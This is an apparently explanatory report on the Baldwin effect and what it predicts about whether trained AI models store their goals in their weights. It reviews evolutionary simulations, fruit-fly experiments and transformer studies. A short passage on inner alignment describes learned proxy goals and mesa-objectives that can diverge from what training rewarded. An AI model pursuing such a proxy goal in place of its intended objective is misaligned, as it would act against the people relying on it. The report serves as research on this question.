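# What the Baldwin effect predicts about goals that trained models learn within a lifetime

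## Two loops of learning, and where a model's goals can be stored

The Baldwin effect is an idea from evolutionary biology about how learning and inheritance interact. What an animal learns during its life does not alter the genes it passes on, but learning can influence which genes spread, because it affects which animals survive and how well they do. Over many generations, a behaviour that every animal once had to learn may become one that animals are born with. According to Radick, in *The Baldwin Effect and the Potentialities for Thoughtful Darwinism around 1900*, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, the palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn and the comparative psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan arrived at the idea separately in 1896. Its present name dates from a 1953 essay by another palaeontologist, George Gaylord Simpson.

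AI models also learn at two speeds. Training slowly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The trained model then learns much faster within a single conversation or task, from instructions and corrections, but it normally loses what it learned when the conversation ends. This parallel raises the question of whether training will eventually put a goal into the weights if the model has to work out that goal in every task. The answer matters for AI safety because a model brings a goal stored in its weights to every new situation, including situations where it is the wrong goal.

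### Baldwin's proposal

An organism's genes and surroundings together produce its phenotype, meaning its body and behaviour. Natural selection acts on phenotypes. Organisms whose phenotypes suit their surroundings leave more offspring, so their genes become more common. Learning changes the phenotype but not the genes, so it seems unable to affect evolution.

Baldwin (1896) argued in *A New Factor in Evolution* that a learned behaviour can become an instinct in two stages. First, when circumstances change, the animals that can adjust their behaviour survive and the others die, so the next generation descends from good adjusters. This gives the species time for the second stage, in which some animals happen to be born with part of the useful behaviour. They have less to learn, so they do a little better than their neighbours, and the genes responsible spread until, after enough generations,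 the whole behaviour is inborn.

In Baldwin's thumb example, creatures hold things with thumb and fingers on the same side of the object until some of them, under pressure, discover how to bring the thumb round to the other side. If the new grip is so useful that all the young without it die, every survivor will have learned or imitated it. The species then has as long as it needs for inborn variations to turn the grip into an instinct. *Organic Selection* (Baldwin, 1897), a short restatement published a year later, describes learned adjustments as the "fostering nurses" of inborn variations that happen to go in the same direction.

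The later stage only works if animals born with the behaviour outdo animals that learn it. They usually do, because learning takes time and an animal makes mistakes before it gets the behaviour right. *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a newborn that must learn to run before a predator catches it. The useful behaviour must also stay the same across generations, a condition the paper quotes from the biologist John Maynard Smith.

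Baldwin also thought that evolution could replace instinct with learning. A nervous system full of fixed responses has less capacity left for learning, and he thought human instincts had broken up to make room for it. So the Baldwin effect, even as originally described, does not predict that everything useful becomes inborn.

### Why this is not Lamarckian inheritance

Lamarckian inheritance, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, means that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life. A population undergoing the Baldwin effect would look from a distance as if this were happening. The philosopher Paul Griffiths, in *Beyond the Baldwin Effect*, calls the impression an illusion, because no individual inherits an acquired trait from a parent. (Griffiths is also unexcited about the effect itself, and thinks Simpson was probably right that it can happen, and perhaps has, without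 major implications for evolutionary theory.)

In *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025) heated fruit fly pupae to 40°C for four hours, which causes some of the adults to grow extra veins in their wings. They bred from the flies with extra veins, heated the offspring, and repeated this each generation. In a genetically mixed population, flies from the eighth generation onward grew extra veins without any heat. Biologists call it genetic assimilation when a trait that once needed a trigger, or needed learning, becomes inherited.

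The extra veins became inherited because selection made gene variants that were already present more common. If heat itself had changed the genes to produce the veins, every treated population should have inherited them, but one inbred line never did. Its flies grew the veins under heat for generations, yet their unheated offspring still did not have them reliably. Another inbred line, which started with 3.9 times as much genetic variation, did assimilate the trait. The researchers also obtained the veins by selectively breeding flies that they never heated. The successful inbred line went through only one such selection experiment, so its details deserve some caution. Wing veins are a bodily trait rather than a learned behavior or a goal, so the case is useful only for showing how the trait became inherited.

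There is a compact way to write the difference down. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from an identity that splits any change in the average of an inherited value θ into two parts:

change in average θ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

Here w is relative fitness, scaled to average 1, and Δθ is the change in θ from parent to offspring. The covariance term measures selection, the tendency of some values of θ to go with more offspring. The expectation term, E, accounts for Δθ, which includes the results of learning under Lamarckian inheritance. In the Baldwin effect, learning does not change Δθ. It affects only w, because an individual whose genes start it closer to the solution learns faster and scores higher.

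### The outer loop and the inner loop

Machine learning has standard terms for the same structure. The outer loop is the slow process that changes what carries over between lifetimes. The inner loop is the fast learning within one lifetime, whose results are lost when that lifetime ends unless the outer loop captures them. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) uses these terms for AI systems and describes the Baldwin effect as selection for individuals "born closer" to the behaviour that others reach by learning.

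For transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, the two loops correspond to in-weights and in-context learning. In-weights learning stores information in the weights during training, so the model can use it without help from the prompt. In in-context learning, the model adapts to information in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, compare in-context learning to the way the water flea *Daphnia* grows a protective helmet and tail spine if it detects chemical traces of predators. A genetically identical flea in safe water grows neither. Likewise, a model with the same weights behaves differently under different prompts. Training produces the ability to learn in context, as evolution produced the flea's ability to respond to predators.

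Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is training a system so that it learns new tasks quickly. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2020) describes the principle as acquiring knowledge or biases that make later learning more efficient.

### Three ways to map evolution onto AI

It is easy to say that training is like evolution, but there is more than one candidate for the role of a lifetime.

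The main mapping treats training as evolution, weights as genes, and a single prompt or episode (one run through a task, from start to reset) as a lifetime. Whatever the model learns in context exists only in its temporary internal activity and is lost when the next episode starts. Ku and colleagues base their experiments on this mapping, but they claim only that both systems adapt to regularities in their environment, not that the mechanisms match. Frank offers some mathematical support. Natural selection and the usual training algorithms can all be written as Δθ = Mf + b + ξ, where f is the slope of performance, M rescales the step, b is a systematic bias such as momentum, and ξ is noise. But Frank presents this as a way of partitioning change, not as an empirical hypothesis, so the shared form does not imply that the two processes store the same things.

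In much meta-learning research, by contrast, both loops change weights. Fernando and colleagues evolved the starting weights of neural networks along with settings that govern how the networks learn. In each lifetime, a network started with its inherited weights and improved by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to the weights in whatever direction raises performance. The program then scored the network and discarded the improved weights, so the next generation inherited the starting weights, with possible mutations. This is the cleanest version of the Baldwin set-up in AI, although nobody trains a commercial language model in quite this way. For comparison, the researchers also ran a Lamarckian version, in which the next generation inherited the improved weights.

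The remaining option treats selection between training runs as evolution and a whole training run as one lifetime. Developers train several models, keep the recipe behind the best one, and vary it for the next round. Wang describes a similar nesting in nature of evolution across generations, learning across a lifetime, and quick adaptation to the task at hand, in which each slower process supplies assumptions that speed up the next faster one. If developers start the new run from the old model's weights, inheritance on this mapping becomes Lamarckian, because the new model directly inherits what the old one learned.

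The answers depend on the mapping, because a goal that enters the weights during training counts as inherited if training corresponds to evolution, but as learned if the training run corresponds to a lifetime. In the rest of this report, the outer loop is training and the inner loop is what happens within one prompt or episode, except where an experiment requires one of the other mappings.

### Built-in goals and learned goals

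A built-in goal is an objective that a model has from its weights before it gets any information from the current episode. A learned goal is one that it adopts during an episode from instructions, examples or feedback.

Two observations help to distinguish goals stored in the weights from goals picked up in context. The first is what the model pursues when nothing in the prompt or episode indicates what to aim for. If it still heads consistently for something, that goal comes from its weights. The second is what the model pursues when the context contradicts the weights, for example when training has favoured one objective and the prompt clearly points to a different one.

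Ku and colleagues ran a contradiction test of this sort on small transformers that predicted points on a curve or labelled handwritten characters. The researchers wrote prompts whose examples followed a different rule from the one then used in training. They measured the error of each answer against the prompt's rule (E₁) and against the training rule (E₂), and computed E₂ / (E₁ + E₂). A score near 1 means the model followed the prompt's rule, and a score near 0 means it followed the rule stored in its weights. Curves and labels are much simpler than goals, but the design transfers to goals fairly easily if one measures which objective the model's actions serve.

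Research on inner alignment also studies goals in the weights. Inner alignment is agreement between the objective a trained model pursues and the objective that training rewarded. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the field's terms. The base objective is the criterion that training uses. If the trained model searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well by some internal criterion, that criterion is its mesa-objective (from the Greek for "below"). This is stricter than "goal" as defined above, because it requires internal search. The silence and contradiction tests measure only behaviour, so they can show which objective a model acts on but not whether it searches internally.

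### An agent with several targets

An example will help compare predictions. An agent starts each episode in a room with a red, a blue and a green target. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the right target and nothing for reaching a wrong one. A sign near the starting point shows which target is right in that episode, so the agent can find out within its first few steps.

Suppose that red is right in a fraction p of episodes, that the sign is always accurate, and that a detour to read it, or a change of course afterwards, costs c in reward. Three agents are worth comparing. One ignores the sign and always goes to red. Another goes to the sign first and has no target until it has read it. The last sets off towards red, glances at the sign on the way at no cost, and changes course if the sign shows another colour. With c = 0.05, their average rewards are:

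| Agent | Average reward | Red right in 90% of episodes | Red right in every episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | p | 0.90 | 1 |
| Sign first | 1 − c | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Red unless the sign differs | 1 − c(1 − p) | 0.995 | 1 |

The agent with a default does best when red is usually right, and it has both a built-in goal and the capacity to take up a learned one. It goes to red if the sign is blank and to blue if the sign shows blue. The two tests can therefore give different results for the same agent, so both are needed. In the last column, the agent with a default gets the same reward as the agent that ignores the sign, so reward in a perfectly stable environment doesn't show whether an agent will still follow the sign when things change. If reading the sign didn't reduce the reward, the agent that reads first would score 1 in both columns with no target in its weights.

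The example also illustrates a proxy, an objective that matched the intended one during training but can differ from it in other situations. If the right target always stood in the east corner during training, an agent might learn to head for the east corner instead of the target, and nobody would notice until the target was placed elsewhere.

In one experiment with this structure, Fernando and colleagues rewarded a simulated cheetah for running forwards in some episodes and backwards in others, so it had to find the right direction from the reward each time. In another, an early study that Wang recounts, monkeys faced two new objects every six trials, only one of which brought a reward. The best policy was to guess on the first trial, then stay with that object if it was rewarded and switch if it wasn't. The monkeys mastered this policy after long practice with many pairs. They kept a way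 of finding out which object to choose, which they could use on each new pair.

It is also fair to describe such an agent as having a single fixed goal, reward, and learning only where the reward is. Its behaviour in the room cannot rule this out. On either description, whatever makes the agent go to red is stored in the weights or comes from the episode, so the distinction matters less for the question of storage than for what the agent would do if the reward itself changed.

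### Four views of what ends up in the weights

On the most direct reading of Baldwin, goals that a model must relearn in every episode become built in when the right goal stays the same and learning it takes a lot of time or resources. Supporters can point to a 1987 computer simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan in which learning guided evolution. Others argue that good learning removes the pressure to build goals in, because models that start with different goals, or none, end up performing equally well. A third view is that selection mostly builds in rewards and learning biases, from which specific goals develop during each lifetime. Still others think gradient training is too unlike evolution for the Baldwin effect to predict much about trained models.

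## The view that goals learned afresh each lifetime become built in

This view generalises the second stage of Baldwin's proposal. If the same thing is worth learning in every lifetime, selection favours animals born closer to having learned it. The argument requires only that the right thing to learn stays the same for long enough and that animals differ genetically in how close to it they start. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) quotes Maynard Smith's standard short version, which says that in a fixed environment, selection can lead to "the genetic determination of a character" that each earlier generation had to acquire for itself.

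The argument is most attractive for complicated behaviour. Half an instinct is often useless, so it is hard to see how selection could build the whole instinct step by step. *How to Shift Bias* (Turney, 1996) restates Baldwin's answer, which is that learning can repair a partial instinct. An animal with half the instinct can learn the other half and get the benefit, so selection can favour the partial instinct.

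### Hinton and Nowlan's simulation

This remained a verbal argument for about ninety years. Hinton and Nowlan then turned it into a small computer model in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), and knew of no earlier simulation that measured the size of the effect.

The simulation is a deliberately extreme case. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and the network helps the organism only if all 20 are right, so having 19 right is worth no more than having none right. There are 2²⁰ possible networks, a little over a million, and testing a wrong one doesn't show how close it is to the right one.

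The genotype has 20 genes, one for each connection, and each gene comes in three forms, or alleles. A 1 sets the connection correctly for life, a 0 sets it wrongly for life, and a ? leaves it to a switch that the organism can flip. The program fills 1,000 genotypes at random, with a probability of 0.25 for 1, 0.25 for 0 and 0.5 for ?.

Each organism then gets up to 1,000 learning trials. On every trial it sets all its switches at random, and if it hits on the right network it stops and keeps it. An organism that succeeds on trial i has fitness

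1 + 19(1000 − i)/1000

while one that never succeeds has fitness 1. An organism with twenty 1s needs no trials and has fitness 20. The formula simplifies to 20 − 0.019i, so each trial costs 0.019 of fitness. This is the model's cost of learning, and it is there because Hinton and Nowlan chose a formula that includes it.

To make the next generation, the program picks pairs of parents, with each organism's chance of being picked proportional to its fitness. It cuts both genotypes at the same random point and joins the beginning of one to the end of the other. There is no mutation. Children inherit every ? as a ?, whatever setting their parents learned for that switch.

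### Why the change starts fast

An organism with even one 0 cannot succeed, because learning cannot change a 0. The chance that none of the 20 genes is a 0 is (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.0032, so only about 3 of the first 1,000 genotypes can succeed. In a genotype without 0s, each gene is twice as likely to be a ? as a 1, so a typical one has about 13 undecided genes. Those genes have 8,192 possible combinations, so the organism may not find the right one in its 1,000 guesses.

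Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, calculated a 57% chance that no organism in the first generation finds the right network. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, calculated an expected number of about two successes per generation, but based this on the assumption that each hopeful genotype has only ten undecided genes.

Harvey also calculated the expected fitness of an organism whose decided genes are all correct. The last column below, derived from those figures, gives the percentage gain in fitness from replacing one more ? with a 1.

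| Undecided genes | Expected fitness | Gain from deciding one more |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2.1 | 49% |
| 10 | 7.9 | 48% |
| 9 | 11.6 | 31% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 19.96 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 20 | – |

An organism with nine undecided genes can expect almost one and a half times as many offspring as one with ten. Both do far better than the great majority of the population, which has a fitness of 1. When Harvey re-ran the model, highly successful organisms usually emerged between generations 5 and 15. Within about ten generations of the first success, at least half of the population's genes typically came from that organism.

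Belew points out that an early winner usually mates with an organism that carries 0s, so most of its offspring fail. The rapid change begins when two winners mate and have children that can win too, and Belew found that this happened at quite different times in different runs.

Without learning, only the perfect genotype would have high fitness, and all others would be equally unfit. With learning, fitness rises gradually as genotypes get closer to the perfect one. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to searching for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you that you are getting close.

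### The persistent question marks

The process slows down because the last few undecided genes lower fitness very little. At the bottom of the table, an organism with one undecided gene needs two trials on average, which lowers its fitness by 0.038 out of 20. Hinton and Nowlan noticed that many undecided genes (?s) were left at the end of their run, and attributed this to the weak selection against the last few. On Turney's reading of their graph, 45% of the genes were still undecided after 50 generations, an average of nine per organism.

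Harvey found that weak selection was only part of the explanation. In 20 runs of 500 generations each, the share of ?s fell much further, to between 6% and 20%. But in 19 of those runs, at least one gene had a ? in every organism. Without mutation, that is permanent, because no 1 remains at that position for selection to favour, so every later generation has to learn the connection.

Harvey traces this to the first winner, whose pattern of 1s and ?s is accidental. Its descendants take over so quickly that its ?s spread along with its 1s, an effect biologists call hitch-hiking. Genetic drift, the random change in how common an allele is from one generation to the next, can then remove the few 1s that remain at a position.

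The size of these forces can be compared. If s is the proportional advantage of a 1 over a ? and N is the population size, selection has little influence when 2sN is well below 1. For the last undecided gene, 2sN is 2 × 0.0019 × 1,000, or 3.8, so selection should usually have won. Harvey saw populations settle on ?s at as many as four genes, where the figure is about 15, because hitch-hiking had already made the ?s so common. (Harvey could not account for the much higher 45% in the original graph, and suspected a quirk in the program or a loosely drawn curve.)

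If goals behave the same way, historical accident may partly determine which parts of an objective stay learned, so those parts may not be the ones best left to learning.

### The footnote about ancestral goals

The genes in Hinton and Nowlan's model set connections, not goals, but their second footnote links the model to goals. It discusses the assumption that an organism can recognise the right network when it finds it. Without this ability, the organism would not know when to stop switching connections on and off. Hinton and Nowlan accept that the ability must exist before the Baldwin effect can start. They then suggest that some properties now specified by genes "were once behavioral goals of the organism's ancestors".

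The footnote's claim that a goal turns into a property is slightly different from the claim in this section's heading. In the footnote, descendants are born in the state their ancestors were trying to reach, so they don't need to aim for it. Baldwin's creatures had to work at bringing the thumb round to the other side of an object, but a descendant whose thumb goes there by instinct might have no goal concerning its thumb.

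An organism can also learn a goal. The agent in the room with coloured targets might discover that red brings a reward, and head for red from then on. If red brings the reward in every lifetime, selection will favour agents that head for red from the start, and these agents have a built-in goal in the full sense. The reasoning is the same as for the 20 connections, although Hinton and Nowlan did not simulate this case.

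Here too, the agent needs some standard of success before it can learn. It could learn to head for red only because it already responded to reward, and the Baldwin effect does not explain where that response came from. Belew finds it almost absurd to assume that an organism can know its own neural wiring is correct, but reasonable to assume that it can notice when it has found something good. In the simulation, the standard is programmed in, is the same for every organism and never evolves, so we cannot learn from the model whether standards of success become built in by the same route.

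### Waddington's flies

The biologist Conrad Waddington, who introduced the term "genetic assimilation", also gave its classic laboratory demonstration. In *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (1953), he heated fruit fly pupae and bred from the affected adults in each generation, much as Sabarís and colleagues did later. At the start, about a third of the heated flies had a gap in a small wing vein called the posterior crossvein or lacked the vein, which never happened in unheated flies from the same stock.

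By the twentieth generation, 98% of the heated flies had the defect. More importantly, it also appeared in siblings that Waddington left unheated, in a few flies in generation 14 and in 1–2% by generation 16. Waddington bred from these affected flies and obtained four lines in which 67% to 95% of flies had the defect at an ordinary 25°C.

The flies had not learned anything, and Waddington picked the defect arbitrarily from several that the heat produced. The change also had a different cause from the one in Hinton and Nowlan's model, where organisms that need less learning have more offspring. Until generation 16, Waddington bred only from heated flies, so a fly gained no advantage from being able to develop the defect without heat.

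Waddington's crosses suggested that many genes each contribute a little to the defect, which appears once their combined effect passes a threshold. Heat makes the threshold easier to reach. By selecting the flies that responded to heat, Waddington concentrated these genes until some flies passed the threshold without it. Assimilation can therefore begin as a by-product of selection for a strong response, even if needing the trigger is not a disadvantage.

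Waddington thought the original stock already contained all the necessary genetic variation. Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2017 with modern sequencing. They found that new mutations can also drive the process, according to the genetics site Genes to Genomes.

### Networks in which learning rises and then falls

Watson and Wiles (2002), in *The rise and fall of learning*, simulated something closer to a goal. Their agents were small neural networks that had to eat food and avoid toxin, each represented by a string of 1s and −1s. The food string stayed the same throughout, while the toxin string kept changing. Agents inherited their starting connection weights and a learning rate, which determined how much each experience changed those weights. They did not inherit what their parents had learned.

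A high learning rate helped an agent find the right response to food but also made it overcorrect. The average learning rate rose for about 100 generations, until nearly the whole population could learn to eat the food. The rate then dropped sharply, yet the agents continued to eat just as well.

Watson and Wiles compared each agent's response after learning with the response its inherited weights would have given. The inherited response to food had become much stronger, so agents had less to learn. The inherited response to toxin remained erratic, as expected without a stable pattern to build in.

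However, the inherited response to food did not improve steadily. It fell below the level expected from random weights while the learning rate was climbing. Watson and Wiles think this was because a fast learner can make finer adjustments if it starts with small weights. So an agent's unlearned behaviour can get worse before it gets better, and a test at that stage would not show that assimilation was coming.

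The learning rate settled between 0.025 and 0.15 and never reached zero. Watson and Wiles attribute the remaining learning mainly to mutation and the changing toxin. They had also tuned the task so that only one or two of the first agents could just manage it. Their result is good evidence that learning can rise and then fall in this way, but weak evidence of how common the pattern is.

Selection can also speed up learning without replacing it. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) describes neural networks that went through a genetic algorithm and gradient descent as separate steps and did not pass on learned weights. Evolution made the networks learn faster, but they still learned by gradient descent.

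There is less evidence from nature. In *Sinking In*, Heyes, Chater and Dwyer consider the Baldwin effect a plausible explanation for complex behaviour but find little direct evidence that it has occurred.

### The dispute over the speed-up

Hinton and Nowlan claimed that learning helps evolution find the right genotype faster, and that genes then come to specify what individuals previously had to learn. Later critics have concentrated on the first claim.

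In the original simulations, evolution without learning never solved the problem. Hinton and Nowlan argued that mating would break up even a perfect genotype, so it would leave fewer than one perfect child on average. Santos and colleagues showed that this is a mistake. If a child gets the first part of its genotype from a perfect parent and the rest from a random string of 0s and 1s, it has about a 1/19 chance of being perfect. A perfect organism is 20 times as fit as the others, so it is expected to be the first parent in about 20 matings, which gives slightly more than one perfect child. Matings in which it is the second parent bring the total to about two.

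Santos and colleagues then ran 100 populations of 1,000 organisms that could not learn. Each gene started as a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. In 14 of the populations, the perfect genotype took over completely within 150 generations. With about 10,000 organisms per population, it was almost certain to do so.

Taking out the ?s and dividing the genes equally between 0 and 1 doubles the starting frequency of 1s, from 0.25 to 0.5. This raises the chance that a random genotype is perfect from about one in a trillion to about one in a million. Comparing these non-learners with Hinton and Nowlan's learners may not be fair, because the non-learners begin with twice as many correct genes.

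In *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017), Fontanari and Santos, two of the same researchers, made the other comparison and partly reversed their verdict. They kept the original frequencies of all three alleles, but in one condition they removed the benefit of learning, which made the ?s useless. The perfect genotype took over in about 17% of runs with learning, while they put the chance without it at about 1 in 10 million. The gap is very large, although the second figure is a rough estimate that they got by extending a fitted curve beyond the range they had simulated.

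Fontanari and Santos found that learning lowers the chance of reaching the perfect genotype when nearly half the genes start out correct (1s) and ?s are rare. Their 17% is almost the same as the long-run success rate that Santos and colleagues estimated for non-learners starting with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, so in this model the ability to learn roughly makes up for starting with half as many correct genes.

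Fontanari and Santos also argue that the original runs showed only that selection favours organisms that can learn, because so many ?s were left at the end. Showing that genes have taken over would require the ?s to disappear as well. That happened in only one run in six, and took about 2,000 generations on average.

For trained models, the speed-up is the less important of the two claims, because training may find good weights without help from in-context learning. The question for built-in goals is whether training will still encode an objective in the weights when the model can already work it out in each episode.

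### The prediction for models

Turney suggests that the Baldwin effect could arise outside evolution, wherever a slow search and a fast search work on related problems, but tested this only with an evolutionary algorithm. If the idea holds for training, the slow search is over weights and the fast one is within an episode. A model that has to work out the same objective in every episode, and loses some reward doing so, would do better with weights that start it closer to that objective.

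Suppose that, in the room with three targets, red is right in every training episode. An agent that goes to the sign first then earns slightly less reward than one that heads straight for red. On this view, training should produce an agent that heads straight for red, even if the sign is blank. If the right colour changes between episodes, the agent should keep learning it from the sign, much as Watson and Wiles's agents never acquired a stable inborn response to toxin.

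This view extends results about connections, wing veins and a response to food to the objectives of trained models. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) notes that most simulations of the Baldwin effect still use simple gene strings, in environments that change slowly or not at all. Ku and colleagues have looked for a comparable shift in small transformers, but they used prediction tasks instead of goals.

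The simulations also give reason to expect that only part of the goal will move into the weights. Suppose the right target is always the small red one nearest the door. Once the weights direct the agent to small red targets, it can find the right one in a try or two, so there is little pressure to build in the last detail, just as there was little pressure to replace the last question mark. According to the abstract of *What the Baldwin Effect affects*, selection tends to fix traits that are hard to learn and matter more to fitness, so the details left to learning would mostly be easy or unimportant. With a blank sign, such an agent would head for small red targets but show no preference for the one nearest the door.

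## The view that good learning removes the pressure to build goals in

Baldwin's second stage depends on animals born with a trait doing better than those that learn it. If learning is quick, easy and reliable, both kinds of animal do equally well, and selection doesn't favor genes for the inborn version. Something close to this happened at the end of Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, when there was little selection pressure to replace the last few question marks. But it could also happen at the start, and then a trait that every individual learns in every generation might never become inborn.

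When learning lets different genomes perform equally well, selection cannot favor one over another. This is called the hiding effect, a name that *On the Influence of Lifetime Learning on Selection Pressure*, by Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff, credits to a 1997 paper by Giles Mayley. According to *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours*, genetic change may not occur at all if the fitness penalty for learning is small enough. The corresponding claim about AI models is that training puts no pressure on a model to store its goal in its weights if the model can work out that goal from each prompt without losing reward.

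### Mayley's equation

The conditions come from an earlier paper. Mayley (1996), in *No Pain, No Gain*, considers an animal with genotype i that is born with behaviour I and learns a better behaviour J. Its fitness is

F(i) = f(I) + B(I, J) − C(I, J)

Here f(I) is the fitness that the inborn behaviour would bring without any learning, B(I, J) is the benefit of changing from I to J, and C(I, J) is the total cost of learning to make that change. Mayley assumes that some other genotype produces J from birth. The benefit is then the difference between the two behaviours, f(J) − f(I), and the equation reduces to

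F(i) = f(J) − C(I, J)

The behaviour an animal starts with now matters only because it affects how much fitness the animal loses while learning J. If two animals both end up with J, one can be fitter only if it lost less fitness while learning. If neither lost any, they are equally fit, however different their genes are.

Learning takes time and leads to mistakes, and Mayley adds that an animal also needs energy to grow and run a learning system. Once the whole population can learn J, selection favours the animals that learn it with the least time, energy and error, usually those born closest to it. If learning had none of these drawbacks, this selection would stop as soon as every animal could learn J.

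The equation assumes that learning and evolution improve the same thing. That assumption seems reasonable for an animal learning to find food, but it can fail for a trained model. A model might learn from its prompt to do what a user asks while training rewards something slightly different. In that case, f(J) would not be the best available score.

### When genes and behaviour do not line up

Mayley's other condition is neighbourhood correlation, meaning that similar behaviours must come from similar genotypes. An animal can learn J through a small change in behaviour, but being born with J might require a large change in genes. If the genotypes in between do worse, the population has no path to an inborn J, even if having to learn J greatly reduces an animal's fitness.

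To test both conditions, Mayley evolved strings of 20 genes, each a 0 or a 1, that produced behaviour strings of the same length. Fitness was the number of 1s in the behaviour. Each individual could learn by flipping whichever single bit of its behaviour helped most. In the correlated version, the behaviour was a copy of the genes. In the uncorrelated version, the program copied the genes if they contained an even number of 1s and reversed every bit if the number was odd.

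A four-bit example shows why the uncorrelated version is difficult. An individual with the behaviour 0111 can easily learn the best behaviour, 1111, by flipping one bit. But the genes for 0111 are 1000 and the genes for 1111 are 1111, so three of the four genes have to change. With 20 bits, 19 genes have to change, and Mayley's mutations changed only one gene at a time.

Each population had 100 members, clustered around one random genotype as if they had adapted to an earlier environment. Mayley ran every set-up 20 times, for 100 generations each time. Some populations could not learn, some could learn without losing fitness, and in others any individual that used learning lost 0.5 points of fitness.

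In the correlated version, populations that could learn reached the best behaviour in fewer generations than those that couldn't. When learning carried a fitness penalty, about 90% of the population ended up with the best behaviour from birth. Without the penalty, only about 15% did. Mayley calculated that mutation and selection would leave roughly 18% with the perfect genotype anyway, so the 15% is not a sign of assimilation.

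That 18% shows that learning without a penalty does not completely hide genetic differences from selection. When learning has no penalty, 21 genotypes get the top score: the perfect one and the 20 that differ from it by one gene. If all 21 were equally common, the perfect one would make up about 5% of the population. It is more common than that because its mutated children can still learn the best behaviour. Most mutated children of the other 20 genotypes cannot, because they are two genes away from the perfect one and learning can flip only one.

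In the uncorrelated version, the populations failed to find the best behaviour with or without learning. Nearly every individual that could learn kept doing so, and the penalty for learning only lowered their scores.

The experiment shows that a penalty matters, but not how large it has to be. Mayley chose parents by their rank in the population, so a penalty of 0.001 would have had the same effect as one of 0.5. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the number of offspring depended on the size of the fitness difference, so a small penalty produced little pressure. The uncorrelated mapping was also the worst that Mayley could design, and most evolutionary programs allow larger jumps between genotypes.

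For a trained model, the equivalent of neighbourhood correlation would be a path of small changes to the weights, each rewarded, that together build in a goal the model now gets from its prompt. Experiments on bit strings can't show whether training usually has such a path.

### How much learning is too much

Learning hides differences between genomes if every individual gets plenty of it and fitness depends only on the result, even when learning takes effort. In *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, Keesing and Stork evolved populations of 200 small networks that had to recognise images of the first five letters of the alphabet. Genes set each network's starting weights, the network then trained on examples, and its fitness was the number of letters it classified correctly after training. Its offspring inherited the starting weights, not the trained ones.

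Keesing and Stork measured progress by how well the networks did at birth. With 20 training examples per network, the genes improved faster than they did without learning. With around 500 examples, every network became perfect whatever its starting weights, so good genes brought no advantage and the genes did not improve.

The best results came from giving the networks different amounts of training. Each network received a random number of examples between 0 and 40, so the average was still 20. Keesing and Stork report that this did four times as well as evolution alone, compared with twice as well when every network got exactly 20. A network with poor starting weights can catch up if it gets 40 examples but not if it gets three, so occasional short training reveals which networks started with poor weights.

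This result suggests that goals could become built in even when learning isn't slow. Suppose models usually get full instructions but sometimes get only a few words. A model that starts with the usual goal will do better on the short prompts than one that doesn't, even if both do equally well on the long ones. But Keesing and Stork studied letter recognition, and no paper in this group reports the same experiment with goals.

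Paenke and colleagues worked out a general rule for when learning strengthens selection and when it weakens it. Let f(x) be the fitness of genotype x without learning and fₗ(x) its fitness with learning, where a higher x means better genes. They define the gain from learning as

g(x) = fₗ(x) / f(x)

If g rises with x, learning helps the better genotypes proportionally more, which strengthens selection. The hiding effect dominates if g falls, because the worse genotypes then gain proportionally more. Selection also weakens when learning adds the same amount of fitness to every genotype. For example, if two animals have fitnesses of 1 and 2 and learning adds 2 to each, their fitnesses become 3 and 4, so the better one has a third more offspring instead of twice as many.

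They also qualify Mayley's point about costs. Suppose two animals, born with fitnesses of 1 and 2, both reach 4 by learning. If only their final fitness counts, they are equal, and selection favors neither. If fitness is averaged over their whole lives and both improve at a steady rate, they average 2.5 and 3. The better-born animal then has a 20% advantage, compared with 100% if neither could learn. Counting the learning period therefore restores some of the selection pressure, but learning still slows evolution overall.

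Paenke and colleagues show that this holds whenever all genotypes have learning curves of the same shape. If better genotypes also improve earlier in life, learning can speed up evolution when the whole lifetime counts. *How learning can change the course of evolution* reports simulations in which genetic assimilation was faster with learning than without it if agents could change only their actions, and slower if they could also improve their skill.

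### Chess programs that learn during a game

Resendez Prado (2026), in *Personality Requires Struggle*, tested evolution and learning on a more complicated task, in which small evolved networks adjusted the moves suggested by a fixed chess engine. In ten of the 20 main runs, the networks also learned during each game, but their offspring did not inherit what they had learned. Each run had a population of 20 and lasted 50 generations.

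The study describes three regimes:

- **Exploration.** With learning on and a different engine as the opponent, the runs at first resembled each other more than the runs without learning did. From generation 34 they differed more, and by the end the variance between them was 2.36 times as high.
- **Lottery.** With learning off, a run typically improved through a lucky mutation and then got stuck, because the program always kept the best genome. One run kept the same best genome from generation 3 to the end.
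- **Transparent.** When the fixed engine played against the same kind of engine, the evolved networks stopped contributing. In three of the four match-ups they agreed with the engine on every move within 13 generations.

The exploration regime partly fits the hiding effect. Average fitness was about the same with learning (0.471) as without it (0.485), yet two of the networks that evolved with learning chose different moves 62% of the time on eight test positions. Very different genomes could evidently perform adequately. But the hiding effect should also make scores more alike, and scores varied more between the runs with learning than between the runs without it.

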